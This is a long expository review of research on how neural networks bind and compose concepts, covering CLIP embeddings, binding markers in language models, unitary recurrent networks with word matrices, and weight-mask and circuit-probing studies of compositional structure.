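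Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP's image and text embeddings separately. They first confirmed that CLIP performs close to chance when choosing between a correct caption and the same caption with the colours swapped, with accuracies between 50% and 56% on three datasets. They then trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings alone to answer questions like "what colour is the cube?" On simple scenes with two objects and eight possible colours, the classifiers were right 96% of the time on the image embeddings and 100% of the time on the text embeddings.

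A sum of colour vectors and shape vectors couldn't produce this result. The sum would be the same for a red cube with a blue sphere as for a blue cube with a red sphere, so every classifier would give the same answer for both. CLIP's embeddings must therefore contain an interaction between colour and shape, meaning some information about how the two are combined.

Comparing this result with random guessing, at 12%, makes it look a little stronger than it is, because a classifier that knows which two colours are present can get half the answers right by choosing one of them. Koishigarina and colleagues checked this by training versions of CLIP to recognise colours without linking them to objects. Classifiers on these embeddings scored 66% for images and 85% for text, clearly below the original model. The information is also harder to extract from crowded images, with accuracy on image embeddings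 falling from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Accuracy on text embeddings stayed above 80%.

They also used a test from research on human vision. A picture contains many green spheres and red cubes, and the task is to tell whether it also contains a red sphere. Red objects and spheres are present either way, so the answer depends on which colors go with which shapes. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, but matching the pictures to captions did no better than chance.

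If both sides contain the binding but encode it differently, a change of coordinates might be enough to make them agree. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP itself alone and multiplied its text embeddings by a matrix A, so that the similarity of an image and a caption became

image · (A text).

They trained the matrix A using captions with swapped colours as wrong answers. On the simple scenes, accuracy at choosing between the correct and the swapped caption rose from 58% to 95%, compared with 100% for retraining the whole model. The gain was smaller on realistic photographs, where accuracy on captions with swapped words rose from 62% to 74% in one benchmark. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

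Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that CLIP doesn't learn to align the two encodings because its training task seldom depends on binding. Few of the captions it has to tell apart differ only in which object has which colour. Their results don't fully contradict those of Lewis and colleagues, whose test they describe as harder because it also required the models to handle combinations of colour and shape that had never been correct in training.

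### Identifiers in language models

Language models clearly can bind. Told that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a good model will answer that Bob lives in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models from the LLaMA and Pythia families do this with shared identifiers, and that they attach the identifiers by addition. The vector at the token for the k-th country is approximately

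f(country) + b(k),

where f(country) represents the country and b(k) marks it as belonging to the k-th pair. The vector for the k-th person has the same form, with a matching marker. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose marker matches his.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt used the same arithmetic as in king − man. They averaged the vectors of the second country over many texts and subtracted the average for the first country. The countries themselves average out, leaving b(1) − b(0), where b(0) is the first country's marker and b(1) is the second's. Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should swap their markers, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok.

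This happened in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, where accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's markers had the same effect. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%, since the markers then matched again. Adding random vectors of the same length made almost no difference. The markers also don't depend on where the tokens are. Altering the model's position information so that the two people appeared to have changed places hardly changed its answers.

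The markers seem to be fairly general. In a version with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the markers with ones from other tasks. Markers from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and markers from a task about fruit gave 80%, compared with 88% for the original task's own markers. New markers made by adding multiples of the old ones also worked, as long as they were far enough apart. When two markers were close together, the model confused the pairs. The method worked better in larger models, but it isn't universal, since Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which the model binds things in another way.

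So a sum can help bind concepts, as long as the model keeps the tokens separate. Each token's vector is a concept plus a marker, and tokens with matching markers are related. If we added all four vectors together, we would lose the pairing, as with the duck and the capybara.

This is also fairly good news for the search for concept vectors. With role matrices, m concepts in k positions need km vectors, but with added markers they need only m + k, because France has the same vector in every position. Wattenberg and Viégas worried that identifiers might be practically random in each text, since they only need to differ from one another, which would leave an autoencoder no pattern to learn. But Feng and Steinhardt's averages could only have worked if the markers were similar from text to text. Their texts all followed simple templates, though, so the markers in ordinary writing might be less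 consistent.

### Longer lists and pointers

Two or three pairs are easy to keep apart. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies lists of up to 20 pairs in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It distinguishes three ways a model could answer "What does Ann love?"

- By position: find out that Ann is in the second group, then get the food from the second group.
- By word: look for the food stored together with "Ann".
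- By pointer: follow a reference that leads directly to the token for the food.

All three normally give the same answer, so the researchers constructed pairs of texts for which the answers differ. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers took the model's internal vector at the last token of the second text and inserted it into a run on the first. If the vector encodes "second group", the model will answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the model will answer "ale", and if it points to "pie", the model will answer "pie".

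With 20 groups, position determined the answers for the first and last groups, but only about 20% of the answers for groups in the middle. In the middle groups, the positional signal was blurred and often led to a neighbouring group, and the models relied more on words and pointers. Which of these they used depended on the order within the group, because a transformer's tokens can only receive information from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes before "tea" and can't store anything about it, so a question about who loves tea requires a pointer.

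Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula that predicts how likely the model is to choose each group. The positional signal is a bell curve around the right group, and the other two are single spikes. The formula's predictions closely matched the model's behavior, with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for treating all groups as equally likely. When the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences between the groups, the signal from words weakened and the positional signal became blurrier. They suggest this may be why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

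Their positional signal is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the tokens has no effect, because "position" here means the group's number in the list, not the token's place in the text. A model can write a marker for that number into a token's vector.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) also finds pointers in a model that processes both images and text. When the prompt contains a request about a shape, the word for the shape holds the request up to layer 19. The final colon of the prompt holds a pointer from layer 23 to layer 29, and the answer appears there only from layer 30. Copying the colon's vector from one run to another at layer 24 made the model follow the copied pointer in 79% of cases.

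### How much of binding is not additive?

Trager and colleagues' interaction term, which is zero for perfectly additive embeddings, also gives a way to measure how far binding departs from a sum. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) varies two factors in short texts, each with two values (a and b, equal to +1 or −1), and splits the internal vector into

h = μ + aA + bB + abI.

Here μ is the average, A and B are the effects of each factor alone, and I is the interaction. For texts that require binding, the interaction's share in early layers was 9% in GPT-2, 22% in Qwen2.5 and 9% in Llama 3.2. In the middle layers, it rose to 49%, 82% and 65%. For texts that varied in grammar, the share stayed below 10% in all layers tested.

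A large interaction changes what subtraction means. Changing the first factor from −1 to +1 moves the vector by 2(A + I) if the second factor is +1, but by 2(A − I) if it is −1. The dot product of these two steps is

4(‖A‖² − ‖I‖²),

which is negative when the interaction is larger than the factor's own effect. This was the case in the middle layers of all three models. The same change of concept then moves the vector in roughly opposite directions depending on the other concept, so a difference vector taken from one pair of texts would have the wrong effect on the other. Feng and Steinhardt's additive markers can still be right, because they measured the tokens that introduce each person and country. The interactions were measured at the token where the model processes the question, and has to combine what it stored earlier.

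## Can phrases be built by multiplying words instead of adding them?

Phrases can be products if each word is a matrix instead of a vector. In *Unitary Recurrent Networks*, Bernardy and Lappin trained small networks in which a phrase is exactly the product of its words' matrices. Word order then matters, and multiplying by a word's inverse removes that word. These networks are good at matching nested brackets, but they did worse than an older type of network on English grammar. Bernardy and Lappin haven't tested them on everyday concepts such as colours and animals.

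### A matrix for every word

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a vector, called its state, which it updates at each word. Most recurrent networks pass the state through a non-linear function at every step. The unitary recurrent network only multiplies. If h is the state and Q(w) is the matrix for the word w, reading "red cube" gives

Q(cube) (Q(red) h) = (Q(cube) Q(red)) h.

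The product in brackets on the right is a matrix that stands for "red cube" wherever the phrase occurs. The most recent word is on the left. The network uses a non-linear function, the softmax, to turn the state into a prediction, but the prediction never goes back into the state.

This kind of composition preserves order because the product of two matrices usually depends on which comes first. Take

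A = [[0, −1], [1, 0]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, −1]].

A turns a vector by 90 degrees, and B flips the sign of its second entry. Their products are

AB = [[0, 1], [1, 0]] and BA = [[0, −1], [−1, 0]].

If the state starts at (1, 0), reading B and then A gives (0, 1), while reading A and then B gives (0, −1). The sum A + B is the same in either order. So "duck on capybara" and "capybara on duck" would normally get different matrices without any extra role matrices. But this difference doesn't guarantee that a network can tell from the matrix which animal is on top. It would have to learn that from a task where that matters.

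Bernardy and Lappin's networks can't contain B, because their matrices are all rotations and B is a reflection. Two-dimensional rotations give the same result in either order, so their method needs at least three dimensions to preserve word order. For example, a quarter turn about the third axis followed by one about the first takes (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1), but the same turns in the opposite order take it to (0, 1, 0).

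The restriction to rotations comes from the way the network learns. An ordinary training step changes the entries of a matrix slightly, which generally makes it no longer unitary. Bernardy and Lappin therefore store a different matrix S for each word, in which the entries below the diagonal are the negatives of those above it, and compute

Q = e^S = I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + …,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Training can change S freely, because Q is always a rotation. In two dimensions, S contains a single number, the angle, and A is the rotation for 90 degrees.

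Bernardy and Lappin (2022), in *A Neural Model for Compositional Word Embeddings and Sentence Processing*, explain that adding the S matrices of two words can't replace multiplying their Q matrices, because e^S e^T equals e^(S + T) only if ST = TS. The additive model is therefore a special case of the multiplicative one, in which word order never matters and multiplying words amounts to adding their angles.

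### Undoing a word

The inverse of a unitary matrix with real entries is its transpose, which swaps rows and columns. The transpose of A is [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], a 90-degree turn in the other direction, and multiplying it by A gives I. Multiplying by the inverse is the model's counterpart to subtraction. Right after the network processes "cube", multiplying the state by the inverse of Q(cube) restores the previous state.

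Removing an earlier word is harder. The matrix for "big red cube" is Q(cube) Q(red) Q(big), and to take out "red" we first have to undo "cube":

Q(cube) Q(red)⁻¹ Q(cube)⁻¹ · Q(cube) Q(red) Q(big) = Q(cube) Q(big).

We can subtract "red" from a sum of vectors without knowing what else is in the sum, but to remove "red" from a product of matrices, we need to know every word that came after "red". This is because the order of multiplication matters. For the same reason, king − man + woman has several counterparts, such as Q(woman) Q(man)⁻¹ Q(king) and Q(king) Q(man)⁻¹ Q(woman), which generally differ. Bernardy and Lappin don't test any of them.

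Unitary matrices also preserve dot products. Writing ᵀ for the transpose,

(Qh) · (Qs) = hᵀQᵀQs = hᵀs = h · s.

Lengths, distances and cosines therefore all stay the same. If two texts have led to different states, the same 50 words added to both will leave those states exactly as far apart as before. Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2015), in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced unitary recurrent networks to make training more stable. The training signal passes backwards through every step, and if each step shrinks it by 10%, only 0.003% is left after 100 steps. Unitary steps avoid this. (Their version still had a non-linear function between steps, which Bernardy and Lappin removed.)

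Bernardy and Lappin conclude that no information is lost over time. This is true in the limited sense that if you know which words the network has read, you can run it backwards to its starting state. But you may not be able to tell from the state alone which words those were, because different texts can have the same product, and the network's best result depends on their doing so.

### Nested brackets

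The first test uses strings of brackets in which every bracket is properly closed, such as {([])}<>. There are five kinds of bracket, and the network has to predict which kind closes next, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Bernardy and Lappin trained on 102,400 strings of 20 characters with at most three levels of nesting, then tested on 5,120 strings with up to ten levels. They counted "attractors", meaning opening brackets of the wrong kind between a bracket and its partner. In {()}, the round bracket is an attractor for the curly pair.

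*Assessing the Unitary RNN as an End-to-End Compositional Model of Syntax* (Bernardy and Lappin, 2022) compares the unitary network with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the dominant type of recurrent network, which uses non-linear gates to control what it remembers. With 32 numbers in the state, the LSTM had 6,300 adjustable numbers and the unitary network had 6,348. With eight numbers in the state, the LSTM had 924 and the unitary network had 444.

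The LSTM was better at predicting the exact next character. But the unitary networks' highest error rate, across the different numbers of attractors, was lower than that of LSTMs with the same size of state. The LSTM's error rate was highest with three or four attractors. The unitary networks' error rate was highest with few attractors and close to zero with many.

The learned matrices explain this odd pattern. Bernardy and Lappin measure the average effect of a matrix as ‖Q − I‖², the sum of the squared differences between its entries and those of the identity matrix. Divided by the number of dimensions, this is the average squared distance by which the matrix moves a random state of length 1. These are the values for a network with 50 dimensions:

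| Kind of bracket | Opening | Closing | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 14.79 | 14.85 | 0.06 |
| Square | 14.25 | 14.34 | 0.06 |
| Curly | 13.98 | 14.07 | 0.07 |

Each bracket changes the network's state a lot by itself, but a matched pair barely changes it. Although it wasn't explicitly trained to, the network has learned to make each closing bracket nearly the inverse of its opening bracket. After `{()`, the state is almost the same as after `{` alone, and more complete pairs would barely change it, however many there are. The network makes mistakes when many brackets are open at once and it has to keep track of all of them in one vector.

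The unitary restriction helped. When the matrices could take any values, again with no non-linear step, accuracy fell steadily as the number of attractors grew. These unrestricted matrices could have become unitary during training, but they didn't.

### Crossing dependencies

The second test is based on a Swiss German construction in which nouns and verbs cross instead of nesting. A sentence meaning "we let the children help Hans paint the house" has the word order "the children, Hans, the house, let, help, paint". The first noun goes with the first verb, the second with the second, and so on. In the artificial version, each string has m copies of a, n of b, m of c and n of d, as in aabccd. The network reads part of a string and predicts the next character. A string counts as correct only if every prediction is a possible continuation.

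Both types of network learned the training strings well but made mistakes on longer ones. The best models had an error rate below 10% on the whole test set. LSTMs generally did better on the new lengths, but larger LSTMs overfitted, while larger unitary networks improved.

This is a very small test. Bernardy and Lappin drew 51,200 training strings, but with m + n below 8, at most 36 of them were different, few enough for a network to memorise. The test strings allowed m + n up to 9, which adds at most 19 more. The best models must have got some of the new ones right to stay below 10%, but this is weak evidence about how they would handle much longer strings.

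### English agreement and a corrected result

The third test uses real English. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The network reads the words before the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg created the task in 2016, and Bernardy and Lappin used 1.7 million Wikipedia sentences for it.

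In *A Neural Model*, Bernardy and Lappin reported an error rate well below 1%, which did not rise even with 12 misleading nouns between the subject and the verb. They gave the same result in *Unitary Matrices As Compositional Word Embeddings* (2022). The result was wrong, which a footnote in the later chapter attributes to an error in handling the training set. Bernardy and Lappin call the corrected accuracy "unimpressive". The unitary network does worse than the LSTM of Linzen and colleagues, and both become less accurate as the number of misleading nouns grows.

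The correction in the footnote is easy to miss, but it is more reliable than two claims that were left unchanged. *A Neural Model* still promises "rule like perfect accuracy" in its abstract, and another part of the chapter still contains the claim that unitary networks can beat the state of the art on this kind of task.

### What the matrices reveal about words

Since a word's matrix is the same in every context, researchers can inspect it without running the network on a text. Besides the average effect, Bernardy and Lappin look at what a matrix does within the two dimensions that the network uses to predict the verb. The last column of this table shows how much of the most relevant feature stays in place, where 1 means that the word or phrase leaves it alone:

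| Word or phrase | Average effect | Relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| in | 4.62 | 0.94 |
| have | 4.62 | 0.78 |
| are | 6.25 | 0.53 |
| , (comma) | 8.35 | 0.58 |
| the key | 4.34 | 0.94 |
| the keys | 5.32 | 0.46 |
| the keys to the cabinet | 11.85 | 0.46 |

The average effect is a crude guide to what matters for agreement. The words "have" and "in" have the same average effect, but only "have" has a large direct effect on the prediction. The last two rows show why it helps to have a matrix for every phrase. Adding "to the cabinet" more than doubles the overall effect, but hardly changes the feature that matters for the verb.

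The average effect also determines how similar a phrase is to its parts. Multiplying by a unitary matrix P doesn't change distances, so

‖PQ − P‖² = ‖P(Q − I)‖² = ‖Q − I‖².

The squared distance between a two-word phrase and one of its words therefore equals the average effect of the other word. "The key" is close to "key" because "the" has little effect. Two words with strong effects can produce a phrase unlike either, as the brackets do, whereas the sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector is similar to both.

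Bernardy and Lappin also measured distances between five common nouns and their plurals. They found that singulars tend to group with singulars and plurals with plurals. The published distances average 6.3 between two singulars, 5.9 between two plurals and 9.3 between a singular and a plural. But a noun is on average no closer to its own plural (9.33) than to the plurals of the other four (9.25); for example, "world" is closer to "articles" than to "worlds".

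So the word classes in these matrices are grammatical. The distances show no sign that the network has learned what "world" means, which isn't surprising, since the task only required it to know whether a noun is plural. Another reason for caution is that the average effects and noun distances in the chapter are identical to those in *A Neural Model*, which suggests that they come from the network behind the incorrect result.

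### Adjectives as matrices

An earlier proposal applied matrices to ordinary meanings. In 2010, Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli suggested that nouns are vectors and adjectives are matrices, so that

red car ≈ R · car,

where R is the matrix for "red". They collected vectors for nouns and for whole phrases from a large body of text, then fitted each adjective's matrix so that it turned the noun vectors into the phrase vectors. A sum adds the same vector for "red" to every noun. A matrix can produce a different change for each noun, which is useful because the red of red wine is not the red of a red car.

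Baroni and Zamparelli's matrices can discard information because they don't have to be unitary. A matrix for "fake", for example, could keep the look of a gun and remove its ability to fire. A unitary matrix could only rotate that property into another direction, and its inverse could recover it.

The two models also treat grammar differently. Using Baroni and Zamparelli's model requires first identifying the adjective and the noun it modifies. Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark extended this style of model to other parts of speech in the same year. In their approach, a verb with a subject and an object is represented by a three-dimensional table of numbers. If each noun and the sentence are represented by 300 numbers each, the table has 27 million entries. Bernardy and Lappin object that such tables are hard to learn and that the text has to be parsed in advance. In their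 own model, every word has the same kind of matrix, and the network learns from unparsed text.

But without a parse, a phrase's matrix doesn't show how its words are grouped. The product of a sequence of matrices is the same however we group them, so "old men and women" gets one matrix whether or not the women are old. Bernardy and Lappin accept this and argue that the matrix has to contain all the possible interpretations, which means that something else must choose between them.

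### Exact composition on a small scale

In a unitary network, the matrix for a phrase is by design exactly the product of the matrices for its words, so researchers don't have to measure how close "red cube" comes to that product, as they do with sums in other models. However, the matrices may still represent the wrong meanings. "Hot dog" is also the exact product of "hot" and "dog", so the network can represent the sausage only if training finds matrices for the two words whose product has that meaning.

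The size of the matrices is a practical obstacle. A vocabulary of 50,000 words needs 15 million numbers if each word has a vector of 300 entries, but about 2.2 billion if each has a full 300-by-300 rotation matrix. Bernardy and Lappin reduce the number by setting most of each S matrix to zero, which left 144 numbers per word instead of 1,225 in their English experiment. They also found their method slower than other ways of making unitary matrices, but the alternatives they tried gave much worse results.

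Multiplication might suit some everyday concepts well, such as the days of the week, where each step from one day to the next is a rotation. But Bernardy and Lappin left semantic tasks to future work, and they don't seem to have published such a study. The ACL Anthology lists no papers by Bernardy after 2022, and dblp's list of Lappin's papers, which runs to 2025, has none on unitary networks after 2022.

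### What "Lappin and Bernardy" refers to

"Lappin and Bernardy" in a citation usually refers to *Algebraic Structures in Natural Language*, a book they edited. It came out in December 2022 with a 2023 copyright date, so both years appear in citations. Their own chapter is the last of eleven. The bookseller Schweitzer Online says the views in the book range widely, from the claim that algebraic systems are largely irrelevant to language to the claim that neural networks merely find patterns that underlying grammars generate. The book includes, for example, Ben Ambridge's chapter "Why Algebraic Systems aren't Sufficient for Syntax".

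In their chapter on word embeddings, Katrin Erk and Gabriella Chronis sorted the vectors that BERT gives to different occurrences of a word into five clusters and looked at what each contained. For "fire", one cluster was about emotion and transformation. This is evidence about how much a word's vectors record of its uses, but it doesn't test whether the vectors of two words can be added.

The chapter on unitary networks is the relevant one for claims about combining concepts. It is evidence that a network can learn word matrices whose products track nested structure, including pairs that cancel each other almost perfectly. It isn't evidence that king − man + woman gives queen, or that the embeddings of ordinary language models are sums of concept vectors.

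## Do networks compute the parts of a composite concept separately?

A network that recognises pictures of one shape inside another and touching it could detect "inside" and "in contact" separately and then combine the results. It could also learn what such pictures look like as a whole, without detecting either part. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, found that small image and language networks often compute at least one of the parts in a separate subset of their weights, a property they call structural compositionality. The evidence is good for some composite concepts but weak for others, such as "inside and in contact". This evidence is about weights, so it doesn't show whether concepts can be added in a network's embeddings.

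### The odd-one-out test

The network sees four pictures and has to find the one that breaks a rule. It computes an embedding for each picture, compares the embeddings by their dot products, and picks the picture least similar to the others. Guessing gives 25% accuracy. For "inside and in contact", the experiment goes as follows:

1. Train a network on the full rule. Three pictures show one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth doesn't. Then freeze the weights.
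2. Learn a mask, which is a list with a 0 or a 1 for every weight. A 0 deletes the weight and a 1 leaves it unchanged. The training task for the mask is simpler than the full rule, because only "inside" matters and the shapes may touch or not.
3. Test the weights that the mask keeps, called the subnetwork, on two sets of questions. In one set, the odd picture breaks only the "inside" part of the rule. In the other, it breaks only the "contact" part.
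4. Delete the subnetwork from the original network and test the remaining weights on the same two sets. Deleting part of a network to see what stops working is called ablation.

The researchers then repeat steps 2 to 4 with a mask for "contact".

Gradient descent can't adjust a number that can only be 0 or 1, so training starts with a soft mask, which multiplies each weight by σ(βs). Here s is an adjustable number, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As β rises during training, the factors move towards 0 or 1, and the researchers round them at the end. A penalty on the sum of the factors keeps the subnetwork small.

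Here are some invented accuracies for the "inside" mask under each hypothesis:

| | Questions about "inside" | Questions about "contact" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts: subnetwork alone | 95% | 30% | +65 |
| Separate parts: subnetwork deleted | 35% | 90% | −55 |
| Whole pattern only: subnetwork alone | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Whole pattern only: subnetwork deleted | 30% | 30% | 0 |

If the network computes the parts separately, the difference should be positive for the subnetwork and negative for what remains of the network after the subnetwork is deleted. If the network has learned only the conjunction, no subset of its weights should be able to compute one part without the other.

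### Shapes and sentences

Each picture rule combines two of three parts: inside, contact and number. For number, the three ordinary pictures have the same number of shapes and the odd one has a different number.

The language rules use grammatical agreement. In one version, three sentences have a singular subject and a singular verb, and in the fourth either the subject or the verb is plural, as in "the senator to the side of the parents are young". The two parts are the number of the subject and the number of the verb. Lepori and colleagues left out sentences in which both are plural because these are grammatical, and a network already trained on English would have to unlearn this to treat one as the odd one out. A second set of sentences tests whether a reflexive pronoun such as "themselves" agrees with the noun it refers to.

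The important noun is always the second word of the sentence, so the network can check whether it is singular or plural without finding the subject. Lepori and colleagues accept this because they are studying how the network organises the two checks, not whether it understands grammar.

They used two image networks, ResNet50 and the larger Wide ResNet50, and a version of BERT with four layers. For each network and rule, they trained three copies from different random starting points, and for each part they trained three masks per copy. Nearly all the copies scored above 99% on the full rule, but one ResNet50 reached only 76% on Inside-Contact. They also tried vision transformers, which never reached 90% on any rule, and excluded them. (*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) later studied how vision transformers represent relations between objects.)

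### Which parts were separable?

The subnetworks always did better on the part they were trained for, but the results after deletion were mixed. In this table, "yes" means the difference between the two sets of questions after deletion was statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column compares ResNet50 with untrained networks, which went through the same procedure with random weights.

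| Rule | Part deleted | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 | ResNet50 differs from untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-Contact | inside | no | no | no |
| Inside-Contact | contact | no | yes | no |
| Inside-Number | inside | yes | no | yes |
| Inside-Number | number | yes | no | yes |
| Number-Contact | contact | yes | yes | yes |
| Number-Contact | number | no | no | no |

The clearest case is Inside-Number in ResNet50, where deleting the subnetwork for either part mainly hurt performance on that part. Inside-Contact, the example Lepori and colleagues use to explain the idea, gave the weakest results. With only three copies of each network, the tests could easily miss a real effect.

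In Number-Contact, only "contact" was clearly separable. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network computes contact in a small subnetwork and number more diffusely, but their weight counts don't support calling the contact subnetwork small. In two of the three ResNet50 copies, the contact subnetworks had 6 to 8 million weights, while the number subnetworks had fewer than 0.7 million. Perhaps the network computes number in several places, so deleting one small subnetwork leaves the others working. Or contact may just be easier to damage. Ruling that out would also require showing that deleting the number subnetwork impairs number more than contact.

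In BERT, the difference after deletion was significantly greater than zero for the subject, the pronoun and the noun the pronoun refers to, but not for the verb. For all four parts, the difference was significantly greater than in untrained networks. The verb passed only the second test because untrained BERT networks often had a difference in the wrong direction, which is easier to exceed than zero.

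Pretraining made the separation clearer and more consistent in BERT but had no obvious effect on ResNet50. This may reflect how the two models were pretrained rather than a difference between language and vision. BERT had general pretraining on text, whereas Lepori and colleagues pretrained ResNet50 on the same artificial shapes they used for the task. Two of the three pretrained BERT copies failed to learn the singular version of the pronoun task, scoring about 65%.

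### Do masks find the parts or create them?

A mask over 19 million weights has so many possible settings that training it might produce an ability the network didn't have. *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (2022) cites a 2019 finding that choosing weights with a binary mask can be a form of training. But *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a similar method as one in which the mask learns little of the task.

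The worry is justified for step 3, because even in untrained networks with random weights, masks could produce subnetworks that handled one part and not the other. Finding such a subnetwork is therefore not evidence that training created separate parts, and the argument depends on what happens after the subnetwork is deleted. In untrained ResNet50 networks, performance on both parts was at chance after deletion, but these networks presumably couldn't solve the task before it either.

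The choice of settings also favours a positive result. For each network and part, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting values and layers to mask. Among the combinations whose subnetworks learned the part, they kept the one with the largest difference after deletion, measured on a validation set. The untrained networks reused these settings without their own search. A positive result therefore means that separable weights can be found by searching for them, which is still informative. The failures on Inside-Contact are more striking because the search should have favoured success.

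The overlap between masks provides some further evidence. In one ResNet50 trained on Inside-Number, the weights shared by all three "inside" masks made up at least 96% of each mask in every layer. For the "number" masks, the figure was between 13% and 52%. Overlap between "inside" and "number" masks was lower still, at 3% to 32%. But the "number" masks often overlapped so little with one another that low overlap alone doesn't show that two masks have different functions.

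A network whose structure is already known allows a stronger check. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, translated four small programs, such as one for reversing a string, into the weights of a transformer. Their masks, which delete activations instead of weights, recovered exactly the neurons that each program used. So masks can find real structure, at least in networks much tidier than trained ones.

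### Does a network use the same part twice?

A network can compute a part separately without having one general mechanism for it. For example, it could have one detector of "inside" for squares and another for circles. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested this with earlier versions of the same masks. They found that networks tend to use different weights for different functions, but fail to reuse weights when they need the same function again.

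In one experiment, an LSTM and a simple feedforward network each received four numbers and had to compute a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Both networks learned addition twice, although one adder would have been enough. When the researchers deleted the weights the LSTM needed for a + b, its accuracy on that sum fell to 2%, but it still got c + d right 100% of the time. After the same test, the feedforward network got a + b right 20% of the time and c + d 94% of the time.

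Csordás and colleagues found something similar with commands such as "jump twice", which the network has to translate into "JUMP JUMP". They trained networks on all kinds of command, then trained masks on restricted sets, including one in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The subnetworks left by the masks did much worse on the combinations missing from their set. In an LSTM, the mask for the "jump" set removed almost half of the output weights for JUMP. The researchers infer that the networks use special weights for particular combinations, even though the same rule covers all of them.

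Lepori and colleagues reply that this study never looked for a subnetwork that performs a general operation such as "repeat". They look for the parts of a rule in their experiments, but only within one task. They don't test whether the "inside" weights from one network's rule would also work for another rule, so the two studies are compatible.

Mondorf and colleagues found more sharing between operations. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string operations and found a circuit (a set of activations sufficient for a task) for each. The circuit for repeating a string could also copy one with 90% accuracy, and the small copy circuit lay largely inside the others. Combining circuits sometimes produced new abilities. Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit could perform "echo", which means writing a string with its last symbol doubled, but the two combined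 did it 78% of the time. But it is hard to see how repeating and reversing could produce a doubled last symbol. Any larger set of activations is also closer to the full network, which can do all ten tasks, so some of the gain may come from the larger size rather than from combining the two operations.

### Circuit probing

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, train the mask to find a circuit that computes a chosen variable, rather than training it for correct answers. The circuit is a set of neurons within one layer whose combined output sorts the inputs by that variable. If the variable is whether a subject is singular or plural, outputs for singular subjects should point in one direction and outputs for plural subjects in another. They check this with a very simple classifier that assigns each new output to the nearest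 of a few labelled examples, one per value. Then they delete the circuit and see whether the model's answers change.

The first experiments used small transformers trained on arithmetic, where the possible intermediate quantities were known. For example, a² − b² equals (a + b)(a − b), so a network could compute it from the two squares or from the sum and difference. Circuit probing found the squares, but not the sum or difference.

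Another network learned to compute a² + b, which doesn't require b². An ordinary linear classifier could still read b² from the network's internal vectors with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing scored 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so its masks don't simply create whatever variable the researchers ask for. But deleting the supposed circuit for b² destroyed the network's performance anyway. Damage after deletion is therefore weak evidence unless the circuit has first been shown to compute the variable.

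A third network learned two tasks that shared one intermediate quantity, while each also had one of its own. These are the accuracies after deleting each circuit:

| Circuit deleted | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared quantity, found using task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Shared quantity, found using task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Task 1's own quantity | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Task 2's own quantity | 48% | 4.8% |

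This network did reuse a computation. That fits a pattern Csordás and colleagues had noticed, in which sharing depends more on whether two tasks have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they need the same function. Here the shared quantity came from the same input in both tasks, whereas the two additions had separate inputs. The other circuits were only partly separate, since deleting one task's own quantity also considerably harmed performance on the other task.

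Circuit probing also worked on a real language model, GPT2-Small. For both subject-verb agreement and reflexive pronouns, Lepori and colleagues found a circuit in the attention part of layer 6. Deleting it made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", or between "herself" and "themselves". Deleting equally large random sets of other neurons did not, a control that the odd-one-out study lacked. In the larger GPT2-Medium, they found a circuit for pronouns but none for subject-verb agreement, though they caution that circuit probing can't show that a computation is absent.

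### Larger language models

Recent studies of larger models examine which tasks use the same neurons. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) located the units most responsive to each of 67 English grammatical phenomena in seven open-weight models. Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between a pronoun and its noun, used overlapping units, and the models' grammatical performance depended on them. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The tasks in each area shared neurons that were distinct from those used in other areas.

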